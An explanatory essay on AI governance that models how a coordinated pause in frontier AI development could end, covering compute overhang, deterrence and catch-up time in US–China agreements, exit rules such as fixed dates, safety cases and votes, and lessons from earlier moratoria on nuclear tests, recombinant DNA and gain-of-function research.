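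A faster restart isn't always more dangerous, though. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) modelled a single company that pauses for 12 months and learns nothing about safety. An early pause still cut the chance of catastrophe by almost 5 percentage points, because the company later had more compute and spent less time with each dangerous model. A pause that began after about month 13 of an 18-month takeoff increased the risk. The benefit of an early pause depends on the assumption that the danger of advancing rises only in proportion to speed. People who worry about a jump believe it rises faster than that, because testers and institutions can't keep up.

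### Fewer chips, or a slower restart

Governments could prevent part of the jump by halting chip production during the pause. In the example, that would cut the two-year jump from 56-fold to 9-fold, all of it from algorithms. Forethought leans towards this approach, combined with slow improvements in software. It also argues that a halt would be easier to reverse if it proved to be a mistake, because governments could restart chip production but would be very reluctant to destroy enormous data centres they had already built.

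The drawback is that companies would have to make AI more capable through better software. Companies with plenty of compute can run large models that reason in readable text, but those with less may turn to smaller models whose reasoning people can't read, which makes them harder to oversee. Software also leaks more easily than hardware. And a hidden cluster matters more if everyone else's stock of chips stays fixed. A secret site with 100,000 chips would have about 0.5% of today's world total, but if that total grew 2.5 times a year for five years, the site's share would fall to 0.005%.

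Plan A favours letting compute grow. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's writers, argues that this is good as long as the countries cooperate, but that a breakdown of the deal is a bigger and more underrated risk than secret projects. To protect against a breakdown, Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". American data centres would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and Chinese ones in Canada, within America's. Each country's chips would also need regular coded messages from the other country to keep working.

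Forethought doubts that a government would carry out the threat. If the United States cheated and China responded, both would lose their data centres, and the Americans might already have copied their new model to safety. China would lose far less by racing than by destroying much of the economy. A few days of hesitation could also be too long if the intelligence explosion takes two weeks. These problems make Plan A's growth in compute hard to justify unless the destruction can be made close to automatic, which would create other dangers.

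A gradual restart would limit the jump without restricting chip production. Gan shows that a company can offset its extra compute by using a smaller share of it for capability research. If its compute quadruples every year, a company that starts a year late can follow its original path with an eighth of its compute instead of half. In the two-year example, the share would fall from half to 8%, or to less than 1% if algorithms had also improved.

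The cap would work only if inspectors could enforce it. The company could still switch the other 92% of its chips to capability research within hours, and checking how a company divides its compute is harder than checking that training has stopped. A cap at this level would also return development to the pace that had alarmed people before the pause, so a safer restart would need a lower cap. But even this cap would give testers intermediate models to examine, unlike an unrestricted restart.

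### Why catch-up time falls

More chips also make an agreement easier to break. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan models two countries, a leader and a follower, that stop capability research but continue safety research while their chips keep multiplying. The paper is a test for agreements such as Plan A, in which the United States and China pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart it in 2040.

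The model covers a takeoff from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Its numbers come from three sources.

| Origin | Inputs |
|---|---|
| Assumed by Gan | Compute doubles every six months; four times the research compute doubles research speed; the follower's safety research is half as productive; what each outcome is worth to a country; the cost of monitoring; 12 months to respond to cheating by the leader |
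| Taken from the AI Futures Project's judgements | An 18-month takeoff at full speed, with a 75% chance of catastrophe from the leader's AI; a follower six months behind, which needs 12 months to catch up if the leader stops |
| Fitted to match those judgements | How fast safety research reduces risk; how fast the follower progresses by itself; how much it learns from the leader |

The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. In the simplest version of the model, its catch-up time is

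*T* = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*)

where *G* is the gap in capability, δ is the fraction of the gap that learning from the leader closes each month, and *a* is the speed of the follower's own research. Learning from the leader slows as the gap closes, which is why a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch up.

During a pause the gap stays the same, but the follower acquires more chips, so if it cheated later, its own research would be faster and it would catch up sooner. Suppose that at first, learning from the leader is 3.9 times as fast as the follower's own research, and catch-up would take 12 months. Two years later, the follower has sixteen times the compute and four times the research speed, and the formula gives a catch-up time of about 5 months. Gan's full model, in which better AI also speeds up research, gives 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two.

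### When the clock runs out

A shorter catch-up time leaves the leader less time to notice cheating and respond. Gan gives each country 2.5 points if both keep the agreement, 1 if both race, and 3.2 for cheating without an answer in time. Inspectors find cheating at an average rate of *m* cases a month, and the other country has *w* months to respond. Keeping the agreement pays if

2.5 ≥ 3.2 × e^(−*mw*) + 1 × (1 − e^(−*mw*)), or *mw* ≥ 0.383

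Monitoring at level *m* reduces each country's payoff by 27*m* points. Cooperation is worth 1.5 points more than racing, so neither country will accept an *m* above 0.056. At that level, deterrence requires a window of at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9, and after that at least one country would rather race than accept enough monitoring for deterrence.

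Deterrence in this sense is weak protection. It requires only a 32% chance of catching a cheater in time, so about two in three attempts would succeed. Reducing that to one in ten at the same monitoring cost would require a window of 41 months, much longer than the window ever is. A government that fears catastrophe would probably demand far better odds, and would then need much cheaper inspections than Gan assumes.

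Several changes move the date:

- **Cheaper monitoring.** At half the cost, the agreement holds until at least month 31.8. At double the cost, it can't start.
- **A slower response.** If the leader needs two months to restart its research, the last date is month 10.9.
- **Faster chip growth.** If compute doubles every three months, the last date is also month 10.9.
- **A more equal follower.** If the follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind, it needs only 4.4 months to catch up, and the agreement can't start at the assumed monitoring cost.

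The date also depends on the risks governments believe they face. Gan's scores are based on a 40% chance of catastrophe if both countries race, although the scenario itself implies 80%. With the scenario's own risks, racing is at first so dangerous that the leader wouldn't respond to cheating by restarting, and the follower knows it. The leader's threat to restart becomes believable only after six months of safety research, and the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. The exact date of 18.9 months is therefore not worth planning around, but the shrinking window appears in every version of the model that has a window.

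The model also assumes that overtaking the frozen leader is a strategic victory. In Gan's main scenario, a follower that cheats throughout a 36-month pause overtakes the leader, but the leader still finishes the takeoff first, at month 39.6. If victory means finishing first, such cheating would gain the follower much less.

### What the pauses gain

The table gives the chance of catastrophe during takeoff if the countries keep the agreement, for Gan's usual 18-month takeoff and a slower 36-month one.

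| | 18-month takeoff | 36-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries race | 80% | 87% |
| The leader pauses alone for about 12 months | 29% | 49% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 26% |
| Both pause for 36 months | 2.3% | 10% |
| Both pause for 36 months and the follower matches the leader's safety research | 1.6% | 1.5% |

A leader that pauses alone for longer than 12 months loses its lead. If better security halved what the follower learns from the leader, that limit would rise to about 15 months. If both countries paused, the pause could last as long as their agreement held.

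A slower takeoff moves the last date of the agreement only from month 18.9 to 19.1, but a pause of a given length removes less risk, mainly because the follower's weaker safety research leaves its AI dangerous for longer. Matched safety research therefore helps most in a slow takeoff. It also makes cooperation more valuable, which extends the agreement from month 18.9 to 25.5 in the fast takeoff and to about month 32 in the slow one. Countries would have to verify the safety work as well as the pause.

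The risks are this low only if the first country to finish its takeoff also ends the danger from the other country's AI. If both takeoffs run to completion, the chance of catastrophe after a 24-month joint pause rises from 7% to 79%. A treaty that didn't cover how the second country finishes its takeoff would therefore leave most of the risk unaddressed.

### Ending on a fixed date

A fixed date is the easiest exit condition to write. By Gan's figures, it also protects the last part of the pause, because a follower that starts cheating then can't catch up before the leader's scheduled restart. In a 36-month pause, this protection begins at about month 32, but the agreement is vulnerable from about month 19 until then. In a 24-month pause, it begins at around month 16 or 17, before the agreement would become vulnerable. On these numbers, a two-year pause can hold throughout, but a three-year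 pause cannot. Two years is also within the range that Bostrom's argument for a short pause supports.

But a pause with a set end date would end whether or not the safety research had succeeded, so the countries might restart with the main problem unsolved and 56 times the effective compute. They would also prepare for the restart. If companies were allowed to use their chips only to serve customers, they could still generate training data in advance, according to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, and improve the efficiency of the models they already run.

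A known end date can also undermine the threat that deters cheating. If racing will resume anyway, a country caught cheating in the last month loses little. Its rival can foresee this and cheat a month earlier, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier month, back to the start of the pause. The agreement doesn't collapse this way if both sides fear a catastrophe enough to prefer mutual restraint.

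A temporary pause can also become permanent through repeated extensions. If it is first extended because alignment remains unsolved, the same reason will probably apply at the next review.

### Ending with a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Requiring one before a pause ends would tie the decision to evidence of safety, but someone would still have to decide how safe is enough. The AI Futures Project suggests having outside assessors estimate the existential risk from each company and capping it at, for example, 1% a month. If three companies stayed exactly at that limit for a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 30%. The group calls this limit enormously high but thinks that even getting risk down to it might be extremely difficult.

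Companies could end such a pause too early by pressing the assessors to accept a weak case. The AI Futures Project lists this among the main problems with its own proposal. Chip growth adds to this pressure because it increases the revenue a company loses for each month without approval.

The opposite failure is a standard that nobody can meet. In the earlier illustration, papers that shared one doubtful theory could never lower the estimated risk below 2.4%. If the safety case had to show less than 1%, the pause would continue until someone found independent evidence or changed the rule. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Plan A lets the pause continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved, and its co-author Daniel Kokotajlo expects that people will not solve these problems in time.

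*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* illustrates how the length of a pause could vary with the productivity of safety research. Gan asks whether a regulator can promise both to keep monthly risk to about 5% at most and to delay development by no more than 12 months. The most capable model would start out 57 times too dangerous, so safety research would have to halve the risk almost six times. At the assumed productivity, and with all compute devoted to safety, that would take at least 17 months, which is within the 30 months the deadline allows, including the takeoff. If safety research is half as productive, no rule can meet both limits. A company that slowed only as needed to obey the risk limit would then be 25 months late, and 52 months late at a quarter of the productivity.

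If safety research makes less progress than expected, the parties will therefore have to choose between ending the pause on a fixed date with more risk and extending it until a fixed safety standard is met. A promise to meet the standard by that date would have little credibility, because nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk.

### Ending by agreement

The parties could instead decide together when to resume. How long the pause lasts would then depend on the voting rule. If any party may end the pause, it lasts only as long as the most impatient one allows. For example, if each party has an independent 10% chance of leaving in any year, a pause between two countries has a 35% chance of lasting five years, and a pause between seven companies has a 2.5% chance.

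If everyone has to agree before development resumes, the least willing party can keep the pause going. Suppose each party independently has a 70% chance of being satisfied at a given review. Two countries would both be satisfied 49% of the time, but seven companies only 8%. A party might also refuse for reasons unrelated to safety, such as keeping a rival from using its larger stock of chips. The rival would then probably leave, so a rule meant to make the pause permanent could end it abruptly. Similarly, *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a* predicts that a complete and permanent pause would collapse within a few years or decades, perhaps in worse political circumstances.

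The default if the parties can't agree may matter more than the vote itself. A sensible default would be to end the pause after at most two years and restart development under a low cap on capability research, unless the parties agreed to extend the pause or assessors accepted a safety case for going faster. This would keep a deadlock from causing an endless pause or an immediate race. But capabilities would still advance slowly, even without a safety case. Anyone who thinks the next generation of systems could be fatal should reject this default and accept the greater chance that the agreement collapses.

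### How three earlier moratoria ended

The moratorium on nuclear tests shows how quickly a jump can follow the end of a pause. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in November 1958 while they negotiated a treaty. They had no inspections and had not agreed on what would end the moratorium. At the end of 1959, President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume, though he promised to give notice first. France, which had not joined, tested its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet Union resumed on 1 September 1961, a day or two after announcing its decision, and exploded more than 50 devices in just over two months, including the largest bomb ever tested. The United States resumed within two weeks of the first Soviet test, and President Kennedy later complained that the Soviets had prepared in secret while still negotiating.

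The countries had kept their laboratories and continued to build weapons, much as AI companies would keep their staff and add chips. But a large nuclear test in the atmosphere is detectable around the world, unlike a training run. Each superpower could also still destroy the other after a surprise series of tests, so neither had to fear that a few months' lead would be decisive. Two years after the pause ended in 1961, the three countries signed a treaty that banned all but underground tests, which suggests that a broken pause need not rule out a later agreement.

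The moratorium on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, ended much better. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists to postpone certain experiments that might create dangerous microbes. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter containment for riskier experiments, but that the most dangerous experiments should still not be done. The US National Institutes of Health turned these recommendations into guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them later, as evidence grew that the risks were smaller than people had feared.

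This was in effect a gradual restart with a safety standard for each step, and the pause lasted about seven months. The scientists gave up little by waiting. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* points out that scientific rivals may be able to restrain themselves, but commercial rivals rarely do. The biologists could also use weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. AI researchers have no equally reliable way to weaken a model and still learn how the full-strength version would behave.

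The US government's pause on gain-of-function research lasted longest. In October 2014, after several accidents in federal laboratories, the government stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or easier to spread. Officials allowed some projects to continue. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a procedure for reviewing each such project before funding it, although no one had shown that the research was safe in general. Critics soon objected that the reviews took place in secret, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered another pause on funding.

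Like the pause in virus research, an AI pause could end with a review procedure rather than a solution to the safety problem, and reviewers would then have to withstand pressure from companies to approve their models. The government could stop the virus research just by withholding grants, without other countries' agreement. But the main AI companies pay for their own research, so a government would have to ban the work and maintain the ban while rivals abroad carried on.
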